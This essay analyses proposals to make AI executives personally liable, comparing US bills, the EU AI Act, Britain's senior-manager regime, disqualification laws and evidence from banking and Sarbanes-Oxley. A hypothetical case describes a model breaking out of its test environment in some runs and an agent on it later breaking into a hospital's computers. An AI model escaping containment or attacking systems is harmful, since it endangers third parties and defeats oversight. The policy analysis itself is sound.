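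*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were under consideration in early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

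That liability would fall on the developer. Hashim and colleagues mention no penalty on individuals in any of the three proposals, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because a short comparison could easily omit a criminal clause. It is also unclear from their comparison whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the 10-year maximum sentence from July. The Act would have an obvious place for a penalty, because a power to block models needs one to be enforceable.

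Like the other two, the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force. The July version would have blocked states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covered, and its sponsors aimed that clause at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Managers of online platforms in Europe

In November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions. It suggested making senior managers of online platforms personally liable for serious and persistent breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, particularly its rules on protecting minors and verifying users' ages. The Commission would have to propose a change in the law before any manager could face this liability.

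The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines, not the training of frontier models, so an AI executive would be affected only if the company also ran such a service. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets prosecutors charge a named senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to stop the company from withholding information the regulator has demanded.

By the time a breach is persistent, the regulator has usually warned the company, so its managers can hardly claim to be surprised. The July FRONTIER Act would give executives a similar warning through the emergency order. The disadvantage in both cases is that executives face no personal sanction for the first careless decision, which might be enough to cause serious harm if the model is sufficiently dangerous.

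| Proposal | Who could owe a personal sanction | For what | State of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early versions | The officer who signs | A false certificate of compliance | Knows that it is false | 4 years in prison |
| SB 1047 as vetoed | Nobody | None | None | None; civil penalties on the developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, or breaking the pause | Recklessness is enough | 20 years in prison |
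| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, criminal penalty | Anyone who violates an emergency order or directs a violation | Defying the order | Willful | 10 years in prison and $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, civil penalty | People who act in concert with the developer | Defying the order | Knows about the order | $10 million per violation per day |
| European Parliament's resolution | Senior managers of platforms | Serious and persistent breaches | Left open | Left open |

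### The case for making leaders pay

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he complains that AI leaders stand to make billions from their decisions while risking nothing personally, and that a corporate fine is just another expense. Both complaints largely fit the earlier example, although a founder who owns shares bears a small part of the fine.

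Tsetis would punish executives only if they release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Fraud law already covers some of this concealment. Sanctions for the other conduct would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act and would apply to a founder who overrules the risk officer in writing. Tsetis leaves open whether the sanctions should be civil or criminal.

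Tsetis recalls that personal responsibility at Nutrafol meant worrying about dangers that were not on the safety checklist and making sure that bad news reached senior managers early. This is plausible, but it is one founder's recollection of one company. A supplement, whose ingredients stay the same, is also easier to test than a general-purpose model, which people may use in ways its developer never tried.

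Tsetis's investments include Anthropic, xAI, the AI infrastructure company Positron AI, and Lila, which uses AI for scientific discovery. Tsetis could lose money if personal liability slowed these companies down, which makes the argument a little more persuasive. However, shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine but not of an executive's prison sentence. An investor might reasonably prefer personal sanctions to larger corporate fines for that reason alone.

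Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that companies building AI that could replace human workers hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output. If so, fines on the scale of current law will have little effect. A company expecting to capture just 1% of that output, or $1 trillion a year, would hardly change its plans over a $1.5 billion fine.

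Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. These developers would pay for any harm their systems caused, however careful they had been, while safe harbours would protect those building more limited and controllable systems. Strict liability would put far more money at stake than a capped fine, but a company still could not pay more than it owns, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Prison could further deter executives, but only if courts could still function after a catastrophe.

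The main advocacy groups have not made personal sanctions a priority. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave Senate leaders its minimum demands for a federal law: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The groups said other measures, including whistleblower protections, also deserved attention, but they did not list penalties for executives.

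### The objections

Schlangen mainly objects that the Sanders-Casar bill is vague. It defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it. Schlangen also observes that the sponsors have described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which the bill lists as precursor traits. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

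These two criticisms don't fit together very well. If the bill clearly covers today's frontier models, their developers would know they had to stop, which might be what Sanders and Casar want, since they support a pause. The vagueness is a bigger problem for people further from the frontier. A university lab with a copy of an open model, or a pension fund with a stake in its developer, would have to guess whether a prosecutor would say the model "greatly" accelerated AI research. Defendants facing 20 years in prison for recklessness would ask the courts to strike down the law, which American courts can do when a criminal law doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

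Penalizing carelessness also requires reasonable agreement on what careful people do. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 partly because the science of AI safety was immature and the standards the bill relied on did not exist yet. Developers have since published safety frameworks and the EU has its Code of Practice, but researchers gave the frameworks low scores, which suggests that the standards are still loose. An executive on trial for underfunding a safety team could fairly ask how much funding would have been enough. Emergency orders largely avoid this problem because they specify what the company must stop doing.

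Other critics warned that AI companies would leave. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. But he wrote on 21 August 2024, after Wiener had announced the removal of the perjury penalty, so his letter is weak evidence of how investors would respond to personal sanctions. Tsetis claims that such sanctions would help, because customers trusted Nutrafol more when its leaders were accountable. There isn't much evidence for either view.

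Officials might also use personal penalties selectively. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, decides whether to issue an emergency order. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. The company could ask for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days, but until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. An executive convinced that the order was political would have to obey it in the meantime or risk prison.

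The bill limits this power in several ways. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and send a copy to Congress within three days of issuing it. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. These limits would make a baseless order hard to keep in force, but it could still delay a company's release by about six weeks.

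## How would a senior-manager regime or a ban from office work?

None of these proposals works out how to judge an executive who carelessly approves a release, but British financial regulation has a method. Its *senior-manager regime* gives named executives written responsibilities and lets regulators punish them personally for failures. Another option is *disqualification*, an order that bars a person from being a director or manager for a set time. Many countries already use it, though for very different kinds of misconduct.

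### The British regime for bank managers

British regulators punished few senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis and the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate. Executives could say they had not known what their staff were doing, or that a committee had made the decision. In 2013 a parliamentary commission proposed assigning each important responsibility in a bank to a named person. The resulting regime has covered banks since March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

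A bank needs a regulator's approval before anyone becomes its chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations, among other posts. The regulator may approve only people it considers fit and proper, a test that covers their honesty, competence and personal finances. It can attach conditions or a time limit to its approval.

With each application, the bank sends a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what the candidate will manage. The bank must send a new statement whenever those responsibilities change significantly. Regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that every bank must assign to someone, such as its defences against financial crime.

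The bank must also keep a *responsibilities map*, a single document that shows who reports to whom, what the board decides and which manager holds each responsibility. A regulator investigating a failure can therefore start by identifying the manager responsible for that area. The map also shows where managers' responsibilities overlap or leave gaps.

Since May 2016, senior managers have had a statutory *duty of responsibility*. To punish a manager for breaching it, the regulator must prove that:

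- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was a senior manager at the time;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- the person did not take the steps that somebody in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager was dishonest or even knew about the problem. It also doesn't have to prove that the missing steps would have helped, whereas a German authority must prove this under section 130.

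Most disputes are likely to be about whether the manager took *reasonable steps*. Under its guidance, the FCA compares the manager with a competent manager in the same post who had the information available at the time. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they questioned what staff told them, and whether they followed up warnings. Managers may delegate work, but they must choose somebody capable and keep checking. A manager who took reasonable care has not broken the duty, even if they turned out to be wrong.

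Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. One requires them to tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A regulator can punish a manager for breaking a conduct rule even if the bank itself complied with the law.

The law sets no maximum fine. Regulators can also suspend a manager's approval for up to two years, withdraw it, or ban the person from some or all regulated financial work indefinitely. The manager can take the case to a tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh.

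The FCA normally starts from up to 40% of what the manager earned from the job during the breach, adds any financial benefit from the breach, and then adjusts the total. The founder in the earlier example gained $80 million from an early release. If the founder's annual pay was $1 million and the FCA could prove the whole gain, the starting figure would be about $80.4 million. The FCA would have to roughly triple that figure to reach the $237 million needed for deterrence.

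Parliament also created a crime for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. It carries up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

### The plan to make managers prove their innocence

Parliament's original plan, in a 2013 law, was much harsher. Once a regulator showed that the bank broke a rule in a manager's area, the manager would have been liable unless they could prove they took reasonable steps. The argument for this was that managers know best what they did and are best placed to keep evidence of it. In October 2015 the government announced it would drop this rule, and in 2016 Parliament replaced it with the duty of responsibility, before any manager had faced that burden of proof.

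The government was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of firms, many of them small, and thought the reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Lawyers had also warned that it might violate the presumption of innocence under the European Convention on Human Rights, because a court could treat a heavy regulatory penalty as criminal. Another worry was that managers would spend their time building their own defence files. Critics saw the removal of the reversed burden as a concession to the banks.

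Andrew Bailey, who then ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, supported the change and thought it affected process more than substance. That seems right where a bank keeps good records, since regulators can demand them, but wrong where records are missing. A manager who left no record of a decision would probably have lost under the 2013 rule but has a fair chance of winning now. An AI law could address this more narrowly than the 2013 rule did, by requiring executives to record their reasons for a release and punishing those who don't.

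### When a bank's AI causes harm

Suppose a bank's AI model wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people. The FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, such as its duty to avoid foreseeable harm to customers. It would then use the statements of responsibilities to find out who managed the activity.

It may not be obvious which senior manager is accountable for a bank's AI, because the regime has no dedicated post for it and each bank decides who is responsible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points to the head of operations, who usually answers for a bank's technology. The head of lending and the chief risk officer are also plausible. Regulators have already used the regime to punish a technology failure, fining the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, in 2023.

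Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in the FCA's view, a regulated business such as a bank and its senior management remain accountable for AI agents even when an outside company supplies the technology. An AI developer may need authorisation itself if its agent arranges loans or payments, and some of its executives could then need approval. But those executives would be accountable for the financial service, not for the safety of the underlying model.

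The British Treasury can also designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which puts their services to the financial sector under regulatory supervision. In April 2026, the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would not put a supplier's managers under the senior-manager regime.

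It is much less clear what a manager must do about AI to satisfy the reasonable-steps test. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a January report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need that AI will not cause harm.

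Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that the regulators rejected the committee's description of their approach as "wait and see". The FCA maintained that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already cover AI. The Mills Review, which the FCA had launched to study AI in retail finance, left the senior-manager regime unchanged. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, nevertheless expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

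The FCA then published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, in *AI in financial services* (2026). Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer Rundle complains in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the document does little to clarify what regulators expect.

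A manager can't reasonably be expected to explain every decision a complex model makes, but a competent one could have the bank test the model on past applications, compare refusal rates between groups of customers and make sure that staff can switch it off. It is harder to say how far a manager may rely on the developer's own tests. The regime gives regulators somebody to question about this, but the manager can't know in advance how much reliance is acceptable.

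The rules may also become less detailed. A bill before the House of Lords in July 2026 would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### What each law requires before a ban

A senior-manager regime needs a regulator that knows the industry well and keeps files on its executives. Disqualification needs much less preparation, because after a failure a court or authority can ban someone who never needed approval to take the job.

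Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can ask a court to disqualify a director after a breach of competition law. The court must disqualify the director if their company broke that law and their conduct makes them unfit to help manage a company. In judging fitness, the court considers whether the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or should have known about it. A disqualification can last up to 15 years.

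A director can avoid the trial by promising to stay out of management for an agreed period. This promise, called an undertaking, has the same legal effect as an order. The authority obtained its first undertaking in December 2016, more than 13 years after the law allowing these bans came into force. In it, the managing director of an online poster seller that had used pricing software to carry out a cartel agreed to a five-year ban.

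During the ban, the person may not be a director or take part in managing a company, directly or indirectly, without a court's permission. Breaking the ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, and it can make the person liable for the company's debts.

American courts can bar somebody from being an officer or director of a public company, for a period or for life, if they broke the main rules against securities fraud and their conduct shows they are unfit. The Securities and Exchange Commission can impose a similar bar in its own proceedings. Courts look at how serious the fraud was, whether the person had done it before, what they knew, what they gained and whether they are likely to do it again. Carelessly releasing an AI system does not meet these conditions unless somebody also deceived investors. A barred person can still run a private company.

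American bank regulators have a power better suited to carelessness. They can remove a banker and ban them from the industry for misconduct that harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the banker. The misconduct must also involve dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness. An equivalent for AI would cover an executive who repeatedly ignored safety warnings, even if they lied to no one.

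The EU's NIS 2 Directive uses a ban to put pressure on an organisation. Article 32(5) applies to "essential entities", which are mostly large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The national authority must first find that milder measures, such as warnings and binding instructions, have not worked, and then set a deadline. If the organisation misses it, the authority can ask the relevant national body or court to ban the chief executive or legal representative temporarily from managing that organisation.

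The NIS 2 ban must end once the organisation fixes the problem. The directive does not require proof that the chief executive caused the failure, although national procedures must respect the presumption of innocence and the right to a defence. Training a frontier model does not make a developer an essential entity, but a developer that also sells cloud computing may be one.

China's Personal Information Protection Law allows wider bans. Under Article 66, a provincial or national authority that finds a serious breach can fine the managers and staff directly responsible between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each. It can also ban them from being directors, supervisors, senior managers or data protection officers at related companies "for a certain period", with no stated maximum. China's general law on administrative penalties normally exempts people who can prove they were not at fault, so the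 burden of proof is close to the one Britain abandoned.

In July 2022 the Chinese authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this and other laws. They also fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each, but announced no ban on either.

| Law | What must happen first | Personal fault | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK competition disqualification | The company breaks competition law | Unfitness, which can rest on what the director should have known | Up to 15 years |
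| US officer-and-director bar | The person breaks certain securities fraud rules | Unfitness | Any period, or permanent |
| US banking ban | Misconduct that harms the bank or benefits the banker | Dishonesty, or willful or continuing disregard for safety or soundness | Indefinite |
| NIS 2, Article 32(5) | Milder measures fail and the organisation misses a deadline | None required by the directive | Until the organisation fixes the problem |
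| China, Article 66 | A serious breach of the personal information law | Direct responsibility; proof of no fault is normally a defence | "A certain period" |

### How a ban differs from a fine

Unlike a fine, a ban from office takes away an executive's control over the next release, so it can prevent harm even if the threat of it deterred nobody. This matters most for an executive who sincerely believes that the safety team worries too much, since they may pay the fine and make the same decision again.

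An insurer can cover the legal costs of fighting a ban, but it cannot give the executive the job back. The company could still compensate the executive with a large severance payment or a promise of re-employment, so a law might have to limit both. A ban also leaves the executive with whatever they gained from the breach.

For a very rich founder, the job may be worth more than any fine the law allows. The founder in the earlier example had a 30% chance of being sanctioned, so the sanction needed to be as bad as losing $237 million. If we ignore that people care less about later years, a 15-year ban is that bad for a founder who values running the company at about $16 million a year. A two-year ban would be enough only if the founder valued it at $119 million a year. Someone who hopes to build the first superhuman AI could easily value the job that highly, but someone planning to retire would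 not.

A two-year ban would deter the manager with the $200,000 bonus if it cost them at least $335,000 a year. A skilled engineer who could not work in AI might well lose that much. Long bans therefore make more sense for founders than for their staff.

### Shares, borders and expertise

A founder who loses a title may still control the company. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sought to bar Elon Musk from serving as an officer or director of a public company over his statements about taking Tesla private. Musk settled by paying $20 million and stepping down as chairman for three years, but he remained chief executive and the largest shareholder. Even a full bar would not have removed his voting rights as a shareholder.

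In Britain, a ban from office also covers indirect management, so it applies to a founder who gives up every title but still runs the company by telephone. This would be difficult to prove if the founder's former colleagues kept quiet. A founder with most of the votes might not need to call, since the directors know the founder can replace them.

Banking law can restrict a person's voting power as well as bar them from office. In the United States, a banned banker may not vote for a bank's directors without the regulator's consent. EU law lets bank supervisors suspend the votes of shareholders whose influence is likely to damage sound management. A ban on the founder of an AI company would need a similar rule, at least where the founder controls the board.

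Distance is a more serious obstacle for Europe. A California court would have no obvious reason to enforce a European order barring a Californian from running a Californian company. A personal fine would be similarly hard to enforce there, because California's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties.

European authorities have more power over the company because it wants to sell its models in the EU. The Commission can already require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A new law could let it keep a developer's models off the EU market while a banned person controls release decisions. Similarly, under British bank regulation, some executives at a foreign parent company need approval if they have significant influence over the British bank. The developer might leave Europe instead, but it would give up a very large market to keep that person in the role.

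A ban could also remove someone the company cannot easily replace. Few people have run the training of a frontier model, and the replacement might be less competent or do what the founder wants. This is a good reason to keep bans narrow. The FCA can ban someone from specific functions, and British courts can let a disqualified director keep a particular role under conditions. An AI regulator could bar a founder from approving releases or setting safety budgets but let them continue research. Expertise is a weaker reason for narrow bans on chief executives who mainly raise money and negotiate contracts.

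### A release despite a written warning

A hypothetical Californian developer sells its models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Its safety framework makes the chief executive responsible for release decisions and the safety lead for assessing risks. The safety lead can take concerns to the board's risk committee.

On 2 March the safety lead warns the chief executive in a memo that a new model broke into computers outside its test environment in 6 of 200 runs. Engineers have written a fix, but testing it would take four weeks. The chief executive replies that a competitor is about to launch and that the release will go ahead on 9 March. The safety lead then signs a report to the AI Office that calls the risk acceptable and omits the untested fix. Neither tells the risk committee. In April an agent running on the model breaks into a Spanish hospital's computers, and the Commission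 finds that the developer negligently failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

The case against the chief executive would be strong under a law that copied the British duty of responsibility. The Commission's finding establishes the company's breach, the framework shows who was responsible for the release, and the memo proves that the chief executive knew of the danger. The regulator would still have to show what a competent chief executive would have done, such as asking for a second opinion or limiting the release to a few trusted customers while the tests ran.

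Overruling the safety lead would not prove the case by itself, because a chief executive may reasonably disagree with an expert. The best defence would be a record, made at the time, of a good reason to think the fix worked. If outside evaluators had examined the fix and the company had added monitoring, the case could fail even though the hospital suffered an attack. A reply that mentions only a competitor makes this defence very hard.

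The case against the safety lead depends on how the framework defines their responsibilities. A lead responsible only for assessing risk could argue that the breach was the release, which they did not manage. If the framework also made them responsible for reducing cyber risk, that argument would probably fail, and the regulator would have to show that the memo was not enough.

The memo is good evidence that the safety lead took reasonable steps up to 2 March. The signature is evidence against the safety lead, because a competent person in that role would not call the risk acceptable a few days later without new results, and would have used the route to the risk committee. If the safety lead had refused to sign and told the committee, the case against them would almost certainly fail. A rule like the British one on disclosure to regulators could make the safety lead liable for not telling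 the regulator, even if they had no responsibility for the release. Evidence that the chief executive threatened to dismiss the safety lead should reduce the safety lead's penalty and strengthen the case against the chief executive.

If these two people had talked in person instead of writing to each other, the regulator could struggle to prove what the chief executive knew. It would then have to argue that a competent chief executive would have asked for the test results before approving the release.

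Versions of the disqualification laws adapted to AI would treat the two people very differently:

| Model | What the regulator must prove against the chief executive | What it must prove against the safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| UK competition disqualification | The chief executive is a director, and contributing to the breach makes them unfit | The safety lead is a director; if not, the law does not apply |
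| US officer-and-director bar | Securities fraud, for example telling investors that testing was complete, and unfitness | The same, which the report to the AI Office would not establish alone |
| NIS 2 ban | The developer missed a deadline to fix the model after milder measures failed | No ban is possible, because the post is below chief executive level |
| China's Article 66 | A serious breach for which the chief executive was directly responsible | A serious breach for which the safety lead was directly responsible |

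A rule copied from the NIS 2 Directive would leave the chief executive in office if the developer fixed the model before the deadline, however reckless the original release was. Such a rule works well for ending a continuing danger but poorly for punishing a past decision. The British competition-law approach fits this case best because it covers the director who made the decision and usually leaves out employees below the board.

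### The amendment the AI Act would need

The Commission cannot create personal sanctions by revising the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. It would have to propose an amendment to the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council would have to adopt it. For most AI systems, member states could already add personal sanctions to their own penalties under Article 99. For systemic risk, the Commission's exclusive enforcement power and the wording of Article 101 are obstacles to this.

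The amendment would first have to turn the Code's allocation of responsibility into law. Article 55 could require each provider of a model with systemic risk to name the senior managers responsible for release decisions, risk mitigation and security, and to send the AI Office a statement of each manager's responsibilities. Requiring the AI Office to approve these managers in advance, as regulators do in British banking, would give it more control, but it would then have to judge executives' competence in a field with few settled standards. Notification alone would be enough to support a duty of responsibility.

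A new article beside Article 101 could let the Commission fine a named manager if the provider broke Article 55 in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps. The new article should put the burden of proof on the Commission and specify whether the company may reimburse the fine.

To create a ban, the amendment could let the Commission order a provider to remove an unfit manager from decisions about models on the EU market. The European Central Bank can already remove unsuitable members of a bank's management, but its powers rest on a treaty article specific to bank supervision, while the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The NIS 2 Directive has the same basis as the AI Act but leaves bans to national authorities and courts. Copying its structure would be legally safer, but a national court would have less power than the Commission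 over a company based in California.

The amendment would also have to give individuals their own right to see the evidence, respond to it and appeal. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that a person may refuse to answer a regulator's questions if the answers could expose them to a penalty that is criminal in nature. Companies have a narrower right to silence. In the invented case, the chief executive and the safety lead could refuse to explain the decision of 2 March, so the Commission might have to rely on the company's documents, including the memo.

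## Did personal sanctions reduce harm where they were introduced?

An amendment of this kind would be worthwhile only if executives who face personal sanctions run their companies more safely. Frontier AI has no record of such sanctions, so the evidence comes from banks, listed companies and dangerous workplaces. Much of it is hard to interpret because a new law usually covers every company at once, leaving no unaffected companies for comparison, and often follows a scandal that would have made people more careful anyway. The most convincing study avoids both problems because the laws it examines had nothing to do with banking.

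### New England bankers and their wives' property

In early nineteenth-century America, a woman's money, shares and other movable property generally became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. From the 1840s, states passed laws that protected a wife's own property from her husband's creditors. Couples who had married before these laws mostly stayed under the old rule.

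This mattered a great deal to bankers because they normally held shares in the banks they ran. If a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose what they had paid for their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. A banker who had married before the law changed was therefore risking his wife's fortune as well as his own.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to test whether banks take more risks when their managers have less to lose. They studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the law had reduced the manager's liability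 most.

Two bankers in the same state, under the same banking rules and in the same depression, could have very different amounts at stake only because they married on different dates, which makes comparing them about as close to an experiment on personal liability as researchers are likely to get.

Other explanations are possible. Managers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger men may take more risks, though age would not easily explain why the effect grew with the size of the reduction in liability. The laws may also have changed who married whom. A rich father might have objected less to a reckless banker as a son-in-law once the law protected his daughter's money. In that case, some of the riskier banks would have had managers who were already more inclined to take risks.

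Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that the lighter liability increased investment in the surrounding counties. This bears on the usual argument for protecting managers, which is that they will otherwise be too timid. However, a county's total investment is a crude measure and could miss projects that cautious bankers turned down.

The bankers' liability was also nearly automatic, because once the bank had failed, nobody had to prove that a particular manager had been careless. The senior-manager regime and most of the proposals for AI require proof of fault, so managers are less likely to pay and the effect should be weaker. The study is good evidence that managers respond to large personal losses they expect to bear, but it doesn't show how they respond when a regulator might not investigate them or win the case.

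### Executives who certify the accounts

The United States introduced a much broader personal sanction in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful.

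Executives can make profits look better in two main ways. *Accrual-based earnings management* means choosing favourable accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. *Real earnings management* means changing what the company does, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts that bring next year's sales forward. A company that is $10 million short of its profit target could reduce its provision for bad debts by $10 million or cancel a $10 million research project. Both raise profit by the same amount, but cancelling the project weakens the company while leaving its accounts accurate.

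In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (2004, published in a journal in 2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that accrual-based earnings management rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, then fell significantly. Real earnings management had been declining before the act and increased significantly after it. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched from accrual-based to real earnings management.

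This makes sense because executives risk prison if they sign accounts that rest on a dishonest estimate, while cancelling a research project to meet a target is a business decision that an outsider can rarely prove was a bad one.

The switch from accrual to real earnings management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is less certain than its many citations might suggest. Nobody can observe earnings management directly, so researchers estimate a company's normal accruals, spending and production and treat any difference from those levels as manipulation. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) re-examined the switch almost two decades after the act in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*

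Even if the switch happened, certification may not have caused it. The same act created a new regulator for auditors, required reports on internal controls and gave audit committees more independence. Investors had also just seen Enron collapse. Because the act applied to listed companies generally, researchers had no obvious comparison group that got the other reforms without the threat of prison.

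Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive charged with falsely certifying accounts. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that they had hidden it from him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. The certification requirement was meant to stop chief executives from claiming ignorance, but prosecutors still had to prove that the person who signed knew the accounts were false. Scrushy later went to prison for bribery in an unrelated case, and a civil court ordered him to pay HealthSouth's shareholders $2.9 billion.

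### What British managers report

Under the British regime, proof of carelessness is enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reviewed the regime's first years using regulatory data, interviews, a survey of the regulator's own supervisors and another of 140 banks and insurers.

Of the senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms. Some firms described clearer board responsibilities and better handovers when an executive left. Around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

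The firms surveyed were answering their own regulator, and it would be surprising if many had told it that its flagship reform was useless. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions involved. This is a smaller problem, because a well-chosen sample of that size can be quite accurate.

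Ordinary employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. In an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body that banks had joined voluntarily, 58% of staff agreed in 2016 that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66% agreed in 2019. This is probably the best sign that something changed inside the banks. However, the mix of firms in the survey also changed, and leaders might have improved without the regime as boards replaced people in response to earlier scandals.

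UK Finance's *SMCR*, a survey by the industry's own trade body, gave a more mixed picture. Senior managers clearly understood how regulators could hold them accountable, but some respondents thought the regime had encouraged people to focus on recording their decisions at the expense of the firm's wider culture. Good records are useful to a regulator, but they don't necessarily mean that the decisions improved.

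### What the British figures show

The evidence on what firms and regulators did is more limited. A firm must notify the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, for instance with a formal warning or a pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers. Senior managers held about 7,850 posts in total, so this was about one notification for every 490 posts. The PRA thought the number looked modest. It could mean that senior managers behaved extremely well, or that firms were reluctant to discipline them or to report doing so.

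Pay is a more direct test of whether responsible people face consequences. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to reduce a responsible person's bonus. But rules on bonuses existed before the regime began in 2016, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made cuts larger or more frequent.

The PRA also found few people to punish. It opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and 16 of these were still open at the end of that period. Most of the completed cases concerned conduct from before the regime began.

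Penalties against senior managers have remained rare. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in finance for misleading it about the nature of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. Neither penalty was for poor risk management.

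The fine on TSB's former chief information officer is closer to what an AI regulator would need. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that did not work properly, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined the chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the main supplier was ready. The personal fine came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the bank's fine.

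No other country had several years' experience of similar rules, so the PRA could not compare Britain with one. Its evaluation also had no comparison group of British banks outside the regime. Banks may well have become safer after 2016, but they also had to hold more capital and undergo tougher stress tests, so their losses alone could not show how much the personal sanctions contributed.

### Why Britain is cutting the regime back

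In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. After 58 responses to the proposals, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the statutory requirements had not further improved governance or conduct.

Its main target is certification. Every year, firms must check that staff below the senior managers who could cause serious harm are fit and proper, and issue each a certificate. Firms with many such staff complained of having to repeat thousands of assessments, and several respondents described the certificate as a formality. A small minority thought certification helped spread a sense of personal responsibility to staff below the senior managers.

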